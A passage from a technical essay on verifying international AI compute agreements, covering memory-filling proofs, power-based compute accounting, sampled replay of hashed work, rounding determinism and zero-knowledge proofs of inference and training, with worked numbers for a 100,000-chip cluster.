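The problem is much harder when the chip is doing permitted work, because that work needs memory. The author proposes that the verifier scramble the memory's contents with a secret key. The prover receives a disguised program that unscrambles a small part, carries out one step of the permitted computation and scrambles the result. As far as the prover can tell, the memory is full of random data that it can neither compress nor use for other purposes. The aim is to at most double the time or memory required, plus a fixed start-up overhead. But disguising a program this thoroughly requires cryptography that would,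 in practice, slow the computation enormously. The author calls the analysis very non-rigorous and says it may well be false.

The author warns that the note probably contains major errors and that the collaborator who helped develop the ideas had not checked it. The author also isn't convinced that the problem needs solving, because the United States and China could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where technicians from both countries would set up each chip together to run an agreed model. That would avoid the exotic cryptography, but the two sides would still have to guard the site and worry about hidden flaws in the chips.

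A simpler version would leave the permitted data readable. The verifier would add up the approved weights and the caches that declared conversations need, and have the prover fill the remaining memory with random data. Suppose this accounts for 95 per cent of the 7.2 terabytes of memory in a 72-chip rack. The remaining 360 gigabytes are too small for the example model's terabyte of training state, so the prover would have to spread that state over several racks and exchange data between them.

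Secret inference would still fit in the memory left free. A prover generating attempts for reinforcement learning could use the approved weights already in memory and add only a 13-megabyte low-rank update. Filling the memory also doesn't limit how many operations a chip performs on the small part that is free. The method is therefore more promising against training inside the cluster than against secret inference that supports training elsewhere.

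### Adding up declared work and total use

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting with sensors outside the chips. Power meters or similar instruments provide an estimate of everything the cluster computed. A separate, physically secured cluster checks that the prover can reproduce the declared work. The verifier then subtracts:

unexplained compute = total estimated from sensors − compute needed for declared work.

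This could work with existing chips, even insecure ones, and the prover wouldn't have to fill its spare capacity. But both numbers on the right are uncertain, and a small difference between two large estimates can have a large error.

The earlier experiments on two V100 chips give a rough idea of the error in the total. Estimates from power readings had median errors of about 13 to 15 per cent. If the example cluster performed its declared 3.02 × 10^24 operations a day, an error of 15 per cent would be 4.5 × 10^23 operations a day, slightly more than 5 per cent of the cluster's capacity. Under the most effective attack, one estimate was 41 per cent too low. With an error of that size, the cluster could perform 5.1 × 10^24 operations a day and appear to perform only the declared number. The undeclared operations would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in under five days.

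Power readings may also reveal what kind of work chips are doing, because chips in a training run compute and exchange data in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models inference as a steady load with irregular fluctuations, because the mix of users' requests changes at every step. In the model, inference fluctuates more strongly than training over the relevant frequencies, but its fluctuations are spread across them. Training therefore stands out about ten times more sharply at its own frequency.

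The model deliberately makes inference difficult to distinguish from training by treating it as a single service. The fluctuations of many independent services would partly cancel out, so M of them together would fluctuate only √M times as much as one. If every server in the example cluster fluctuated equally, 11,875 servers doing independent inference would together fluctuate about 109 times as much as one server. If the other 625 servers, or 5 per cent, secretly trained in step, their fluctuations would add up fully and be almost six times as large as those from inference.

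A prover could try to remove the training rhythm from its power use. The reviewer of Plan A asked an AI model to write a training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The program did this fairly well by changing the size of its matrix multiplications, which varied the chip's power draw between about 100 and 250 watts, and it still performed real training. Disguising a large run would presumably slow it down somewhat, but a verifier can't treat the absence of a training rhythm as proof that no training took place.

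### Limiting inflated claims about declared work

A prover can make the unexplained share of its capacity look small by overstating the resources its declared work uses. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that the verifier rerun requests, record the chip-hours or memory they take, and check that the total accounts for most of the servers' capacity. The verifier then uses its own measurement instead of the prover's figure, and that measurement includes the time chips spend waiting for memory.

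Including the waiting time is convenient for an honest operator, but it also hides unused arithmetic capacity. In the example, declared work occupies the working chips all the time. If the idle and broken chips are off, a verifier counting chip-hours could find none missing, although 39 per cent of the cluster's arithmetic capacity is still available. A secret job that needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic could use some of it. To detect it, the verifier would have to look for the extra power it draws or for delays in the declared work.

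A prover can also inflate the compute a workload appears to need by using deliberately slow software, because the rerun will be slow too. This is why Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best possible utilization on a given cluster, together with its power use, as an open research problem. The memory rule from the research note gives a first estimate. For 100 users with short contexts, one step on eight chips should take about 7.8 milliseconds. If the declared software takes 20 milliseconds, better software could free up to 61 per cent of the chips' time, and the prover would have to explain the difference.

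The explanation may be partly true, since real programs also spend time reading caches and exchanging data between chips. The verifier has to allow for this time, but the prover can exploit the allowance. If the verifier allows 20 per cent more than the best possible time, a prover with ideal software could free as much as a sixth of the declared chip time.

A prover that claims to have processed the same input a thousand times could have calculated the answer once and copied it. A verifier could therefore count identical inputs only once, unless the prover can show why it had to repeat the computation. This rule wouldn't catch a prover that uses a small model to imitate the declared one, because each request is different.

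Domestic regulators could start with simpler records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer, in case the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, restricts it. The auditor would use allocation logs, bills and usage data to make a machine-based count for each customer. A customer using 10,000 chips for 30 days at 40 per cent utilization would reach about 10^25 FLOP. Cloud companies could also issue warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of a threshold, which wouldn't require access to the customer's code. Ansari reports this idea from earlier work.

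These audits are designed to catch customers and offer less protection against a cloud company that trains a model on chips it records as unrented. To detect this, an auditor would have to add up all customers' chip-hours, compare the sum with the chip-hours available from the company's whole stock of chips, and check the remainder with power meters or inspections.

### How large a margin to accept

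No combination of these methods will explain every operation, so the parties have to agree on how much can remain unexplained. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the limit at about 5 per cent, because a state might already have about 5 per cent of its compute in secret data centres, and a smaller amount of secret inference on monitored chips would add little. For comparison, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15 per cent. When the author wrote this, nobody had demonstrated accounting that covered more than 95 per cent of computation. The author later became more optimistic and expected prototypes of some of the methods, probably including proof of memory, within months.

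The right margin depends heavily on the estimate of hidden chips. If hidden chips make up only 0.1 per cent of the world's compute, as the AI Futures Project hopes, a 5 per cent margin on monitored chips would give a cheating state up to 50 times as much secret compute as its hidden sites provide, making the margin the weakest part of the agreement.

A percentage margin also allows more unexplained compute as clusters grow. On a million chips of the same type, a 5 per cent margin would allow 10^25 FLOP in 2.3 days instead of 23. An agreement could instead set an absolute limit for each cluster and period. Keeping the unexplained total on the 100,000-chip cluster below 10^25 FLOP a year would require a margin of 0.32 per cent of capacity, which is far smaller than the errors in the power measurements so far.

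Other controls can make a larger margin tolerable. If the verifier wipes each rack's memory once a day, a 5 per cent margin allows only 4.3 × 10^23 operations between wipes. That is enough for a secret experiment but not for a run of 10^25 FLOP, unless the prover can carry the changed weights past both the wipes and the traffic limits.

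## Re-running a sample and judging the result

To test a declaration, the verifier picks some of the recorded hashes and requires the prover to account for them. Cankaya would do this in an auditing environment inside the prover's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. The environment could be as small as three racks. It contains at least three small clusters from different supply chains: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

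### One challenge from hash to verdict

1. The verifier sends the chosen hash into the environment over a one-way optical link. The prover watches the link to make sure that nothing travels back along it.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hash, the matching entries in its manifest, and the settings under which the computation ran.
3. Each cluster hashes the data, compares the result with the challenged hash, and reassembles the packets into prompts, answers or files.
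4. Each cluster repeats the computation and compares the output with the record.
5. Each cluster checks the work against the agreed rules, such as a list of approved models.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the environment unless they agree.
7. The verdict leaves on a link that both parties can read. If all is well, it contains only the challenged hashes. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

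A challenge can fail in three ways:

- **The record is missing.** If the prover can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed outright. A softer rule would let a cheat escape any awkward challenge by losing the record.
- **The output doesn't match.** The prover may have run something else or given false settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The verifier has to investigate.
- **The clusters disagree.** No verdict leaves, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation. The prover's cluster could disagree on purpose to block a bad verdict. The verifier's cluster could do so to leak information, at one bit per deliberate fault. Cankaya would have the parties agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

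The verifier can issue a challenge for as long as the prover has to keep the data. A prover who cheats therefore has to evade future inspection software as well as today's.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction p of all pieces is false. A piece chosen at random is honest with probability 1 − p, and n pieces chosen independently are all honest with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false piece is therefore

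1 − (1 − p)^n.

If more than 0.1 per cent of the pieces were false, 3,000 random checks would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the checks do find nothing, the verifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of the pieces are false. This confidence level describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that the prover is honest.

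| Checks, all clean | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

The total number of pieces doesn't appear in the formula, so a cluster ten times as large needs no more checks if the same percentage of pieces is falsified. By the deterrence calculation at the start, a prover whose gain is nine times its penalty needs to face a detection probability above 90 per cent. About 2,300 checks achieve this if the prover has to falsify at least 0.1 per cent of its pieces to gain anything.

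### From false pieces to false FLOP

Pieces differ greatly in size, so a limit on the share of false pieces does not by itself limit FLOP. In the earlier example, the declared compute of the 100,000-chip cluster is 3.02 × 10^24 FLOP a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites usage data in which an average request has about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of reply. At that size, one request takes about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, and the cluster serves about 2.5 billion requests a day.

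After 3,000 clean checks, up to 2.5 million of those requests could still be false. Without a compute cap, a prover could attribute any amount of computing to a single false request. Even with the cap of 3 × 10^18 FLOP per piece, 2.5 million false pieces could account for 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the whole declaration. A prover could therefore fill most of its budget with a million huge invented requests, hide them among billions of tiny real ones, and probably pass.

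To close this gap, the verifier can either set a much lower cap or weight the sample by compute. In a weighted sample, the verifier picks pieces to replay at random, with each piece's chance of selection proportional to its declared FLOP. Now p is the false share of the declared compute, and 3,000 clean checks limit it to 0.1 per cent, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP a day. At that rate, a secret run would need about nine years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Even if every sampled piece were at the cap, replaying them all would take 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the declared work.

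The verifier needs the FLOP figures in the manifest to weight its sample by compute, because picking hashes at random wouldn't do this. Each hash covers a fixed number of packets, so a request with a million-token prompt and a ten-token answer takes a lot of compute but has very few outgoing hashes. The prover writes the FLOP figures, but it gains little by understating the figure for a piece of work to avoid a check, because the missing operations then show up as unexplained capacity.

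### Why an honest replay can differ in the last digits

AI chips often seem to give different results for the same computation because of rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. To compute a single number in a model, a chip adds thousands of products and splits the sum among parallel units. A different split gives a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes which token the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too.

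*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, distinguishes two sources of variation. In most cases, the software sets the order of addition by fixed rules that depend on the chip type, software version, the way chips share the model and the number of requests in the batch. The same settings always give the same order. The exception is atomic addition, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

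Cankaya tested whether inference runs are repeatable on rented Nvidia chips, using unmodified software and mostly texts of about 10,000 tokens. With the settings fixed, repeated runs produced bit-for-bit identical results, even on different physical chips of the same type. The number of other requests in the batch could affect a result, but their content never did. A few models with weights compressed to integers varied between runs, which he traced to routines that use atomic addition. One of them, Qwen3 8B, became repeatable when he switched to another routine.

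He then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the chips' rounding. For blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it reproduced every bit of the intermediate results from four types of Nvidia chip. It also reproduced complete passes through the model on short texts. It failed on very short texts on the H100, where a proprietary Nvidia routine produced different values for 38 per cent of the numbers in one step. The program doesn't yet cover training, chips from other makers, or mixture-of-experts models, which most leading developers use. The mixture-of-experts models he ran gave repeatable results with one exception, so he expects the method to extend to them.

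For an exact replay, the prover has to record the chip type, the exact weights, how the model is split across chips, the software versions, the batch size at each step, and the seed and settings for random sampling. Only the batch size changes while the service runs, and recording it takes one integer per step.

Replaying a sample of this size takes little compute. Cankaya calculates that repeating 3,200 average requests on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which about three server processors could perform in a day. Replaying 32,000 texts of 100,000 tokens each in the same time would take several hundred processors. Imitating the rounding would multiply both processor counts by at least ten, so the larger audit would need thousands.

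A developer can also make the results independent of the batch. Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20 per cent of its throughput this way, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 models. Verde, a research system, fixes the order of operations and calculates in FP32, so that several types of Nvidia chip give identical results. However, chips work more slowly in FP32 than in shorter formats.

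### Accepting small differences

Other methods tolerate rounding differences. DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), processes the finished text in a single pass and checks for deviations larger than rounding would explain. According to Cankaya, it can verify the number format of the weights, or any other property with at least as large an effect on the results. TOPLOC stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate results for every 32 tokens. It worked across different types of chip, and in its tests it detected changed models, prompts and number formats without error.

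These methods are good at catching a swapped model but poor at catching subtler changes. When Cankaya compared A100 results with a replay on an H100, compressing the weights differently produced a difference more than 20 times as large as the background difference between the chips. The effect of changing the batch size was indistinguishable from that background.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) studies a much looser comparison, in which two answers match if their meanings are similar enough. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from other questions. But it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question, even though the verifier used the median of five re-runs. More re-runs wouldn't have helped, because they only make the measured distance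 between answers more precise, and the fabrications were within the permitted distance. A threshold calculated separately for each execution rejected 19 of the 29 fabrications.

This changes the sampling formula, which assumes that a check always recognises a false piece. If it does so only with probability d, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − p × d)^n.

With d = 2/29, as for Alimoğlu's fixed threshold, 3,000 clean checks limit the false share to about 1.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent when d = 1. If a cheat can always stay within the tolerance, d is zero and no number of checks is enough. Exact replay needs no tolerance, so it is worth considerable effort.

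### What replay reveals about compute

Replay lets the verifier calculate for itself how much compute a piece needs. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2 × m × k × n operations, so the verifier can add up the operations in the replayed program and compare the total with the manifest. If the replay also reproduces the rounding, it confirms the batch size and how the chips shared the work. Cankaya suggests using these details to simulate how busy the chips were and comparing the result with the number of tokens they produced.

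Re-running a sample measures the compute needed to repeat that piece of work by the declared method, but the prover may have used less. It could have reused a cache, copied an earlier answer or used a smaller model to imitate the declared one, and the replay would still match.

The chips may also have done more work than the replay shows. In the earlier example, eight chips served 100 users with short contexts. Each step took 7.8 milliseconds because the chips had to read all the weights, but the arithmetic took only 2.5 milliseconds. The operator could add 200 secret requests to the batch, which would raise the arithmetic time to 7.5 milliseconds and hardly slow the service. A replay of one declared request would use the declared batch size of 100 instead of the actual 300, so its rounding would probably not match the original's.

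Rounding differences don't always reveal the batch size. In Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect on the results of processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Software that makes results independent of the batch removes this evidence entirely. An agreement could therefore require the prover to use routines whose rounding depends on the batch size, although this makes honest replay harder.

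### Who runs the replay

| Method | What the prover has to expose | Cost of a check compared with the original computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on hardware the verifier trusts | Weights, code and users' prompts pass through a rival's machines | About the same, or at least ten times as much if software imitates the chips | The machines may leak secrets |
| Replay on the prover's hardware | Hashes, sizes and running times | About the same | The verifier can't see which program ran |
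| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and, in most systems, the model's architecture | From dozens of times to a million times | Proofs are costly and often cover a simplified calculation |

If the verifier trusts the replay hardware, it knows exactly which program ran and can inspect it. The prover worries about leaks. Cankaya thinks that shielding and jamming can push hidden channels below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a megabyte of training code would take just over two hours. He wants stricter protection for the auditing environment than for the rest of the site, since even a few leaked bits could matter there.

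Re-running the sample on the prover's own hardware keeps the secrets safe, but the verifier can check only the limits on input, output and compute described earlier. It can't tell whether the program was permitted unless it can also match the frozen package to an approved list.

Cankaya proposes a way to re-run calculations on fast chips without having to trust them. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts sends the inputs to an ordinary AI chip, withholds the output that the prover claimed, and compares the chip's answer with that claim. Withholding the claimed output forces the chip to do the calculation, because a tampered chip could otherwise return the claimed output as its own answer. The verifier must also cut the chip off from the prover's records so that it can't look up the answer there.

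### The price of zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's machines never have to handle the prover's data. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback that could replace the auditing environment once they require little enough computation.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is far too slow to prove every answer, but Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could complete about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to limit the false share to 0.028 per cent on a cluster of 200,000 chips. He expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to take only ten times as long, because zkLLM's proving time grew slowly with model size. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the same 100 chips would complete about 108 proofs a day and could rule out only a false share above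 roughly 3 per cent.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token computation by Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one chip. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Per parameter and token, it was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of this gain must come from a newer chip. At public prices, proving a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents.

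Sable has two drawbacks for a treaty. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which agreed with the normal version on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. A prover can't use Sable to account for answers from an ordinary model, so the prover would have to serve the whole-number version. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, a number that 3,000 checks a day would reach in less than a week.

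FlashProve, from the AI developer Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg describes its test on a Llama 4 model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method, cites 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. FlashProve also replaces the model with a whole-number version.

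*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a method meant to prove the outputs of unmodified services in their usual number formats. In calibration on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication. However, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is still far from usable for large services.

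### Is a millionfold overhead affordable?

The researcher whose experimental proofs took a million times as long as the computation argued that this slowdown is acceptable if only a sample of tokens is proved. Proving one token in a billion would catch a cheat after about a billion false tokens on average. A contributor to Plan A, who had dismissed such proofs as requiring too much computation, at first accepted the argument. After talking to specialists, the contributor replied that a proof has to cover every token in the context, which multiplies the work by about 10,000 for a typical context of about 10,000 tokens.

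The reply is decisive at that overhead. The cluster would need almost five years to complete 3,000 checks at one proof every 14 hours, the rate calculated earlier for a 10,000-token prompt.

The newer systems are much faster to begin with. If FlashProve's proving time grew in proportion to the active parameters and the context length, proving one token from a 100-billion-parameter model after a 10,000-token prompt would take about an hour on an H100. A hundred H100s, or 0.1 per cent of the example cluster, could then complete about 2,400 proofs a day. Nobody has tested the system at that size, but the estimate suggests that context length no longer rules out sampling.

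Rounding and software errors may be harder obstacles. Nobody has yet put Cankaya's imitation of chip rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof, and he calls this an open and intricate problem. Earlier proof systems have also had bugs that let a prover prove false statements undetected.

### Proving the FLOP of a training run

Training is harder to prove because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, propose a design that they expect to add only 2 to 10 per cent:

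1. Before training, the developer commits to a description of one training step, the dataset, the starting weights and a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in that result.
4. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the step on ordinary chips, and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the committed description.

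The compute-intensive proof covers only the chosen entries. If 1 per cent of all entries are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 contains none of them is about 10^−20.

Each proof also carries a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP of step t,

and the proof is valid only if F(t) is no higher than the declared maximum. This is the most direct way yet proposed to enforce a FLOP budget. The count comes from the committed description, so it covers the steps of the declared run and not other work on the same chips. It also starts at zero. A developer could train a model in secret and submit the result as its starting weights, unless the verifier checks where those weights came from.

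The 2 to 10 per cent is an estimate for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and it excludes the proofs themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect verification to add a fraction of a per cent of the training budget, because the auditor challenges few steps. The difference from the older figure therefore comes partly from proving a sample instead of everything. The largest part of the estimate is the overhead of making training repeatable, which was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. When several chips share a single matrix multiplication, the repeatable settings now available reduce the bandwidth for combining their results by 64 to 89 per cent.

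Storage limits how far back the auditor can look. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. For older steps, the developer must either keep every copy or repeat the training from a saved checkpoint.

The design covers only the initial training of dense models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to have a deployable proof of concept in about three years. Earlier systems can prove a backward pass. One, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model. But these systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, not the floating-point operations the chips perform. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider proving the backward pass at scale the riskiest step in their plan and accept that failure would force them to rethink the plan.

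### Telling a fault from a violation

A hash mismatch can result from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or from checking software that handles an unusual case incorrectly. Cankaya warns that the checks will deter nobody if the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

False alarms would be routine unless the checks were very precise. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per check, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year at one cluster. The rate in Alimoğlu's test, one in 45, would produce about 67 a day.

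Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the steps open. A plausible order would be:

1. Repeat the replay on other machines, to rule out a fault in the checking equipment.
2. Try other batch sizes and software versions, to see whether the prover recorded a setting incorrectly.
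3. Run the same piece on the chip that first produced it, to see whether the chip makes the error again.
4. Replay more pieces from the same rack and the same hour.

A flipped bit should affect an isolated piece. A defective chip may spoil many pieces, but inspectors can remove and test it. Repeated mismatches that aren't tied to any particular chip or recorded setting are much more suspicious. A prover could still imitate a fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing hardware corruption from deliberate deviation as an unsolved problem.

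A small allowance for faults would do little harm. If the parties accepted one unexplained mismatch per million pieces, the prover could falsify about 2,500 average requests a day on the example cluster. These would account for only 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and their replies could carry about 3.4 megabytes of hidden data. But the real fault rate has to be that low, and the verifier has to measure it on equipment the prover can't influence. Confirming it takes millions of checks, which would take years at 3,000 a day.

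Missing records need a different rule because the verifier has nothing to replay. Alimoğlu points out that a verifier in an open network can't tell whether the prover refused to answer, the connection failed or the verifier's own equipment was at fault. The monitored link in Cankaya's design would at least show that the challenge arrived, so a missing answer would mean that the prover had either lost the record or refused to provide it. The prover can guard against losses by keeping several copies.

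If 3,000 pieces sampled in proportion to their declared compute all pass replay, the verifier can state in its verdict, with 95 per cent confidence, that pieces that would fail account for at most 0.1 per cent of the compute declared for that period. If a piece fails, the verifier can say that its output doesn't follow from the declared model, input and settings, but can't yet say why, or how much computing the prover used for something else. The parties therefore need to decide in advance what happens when a mismatch remains unexplained.
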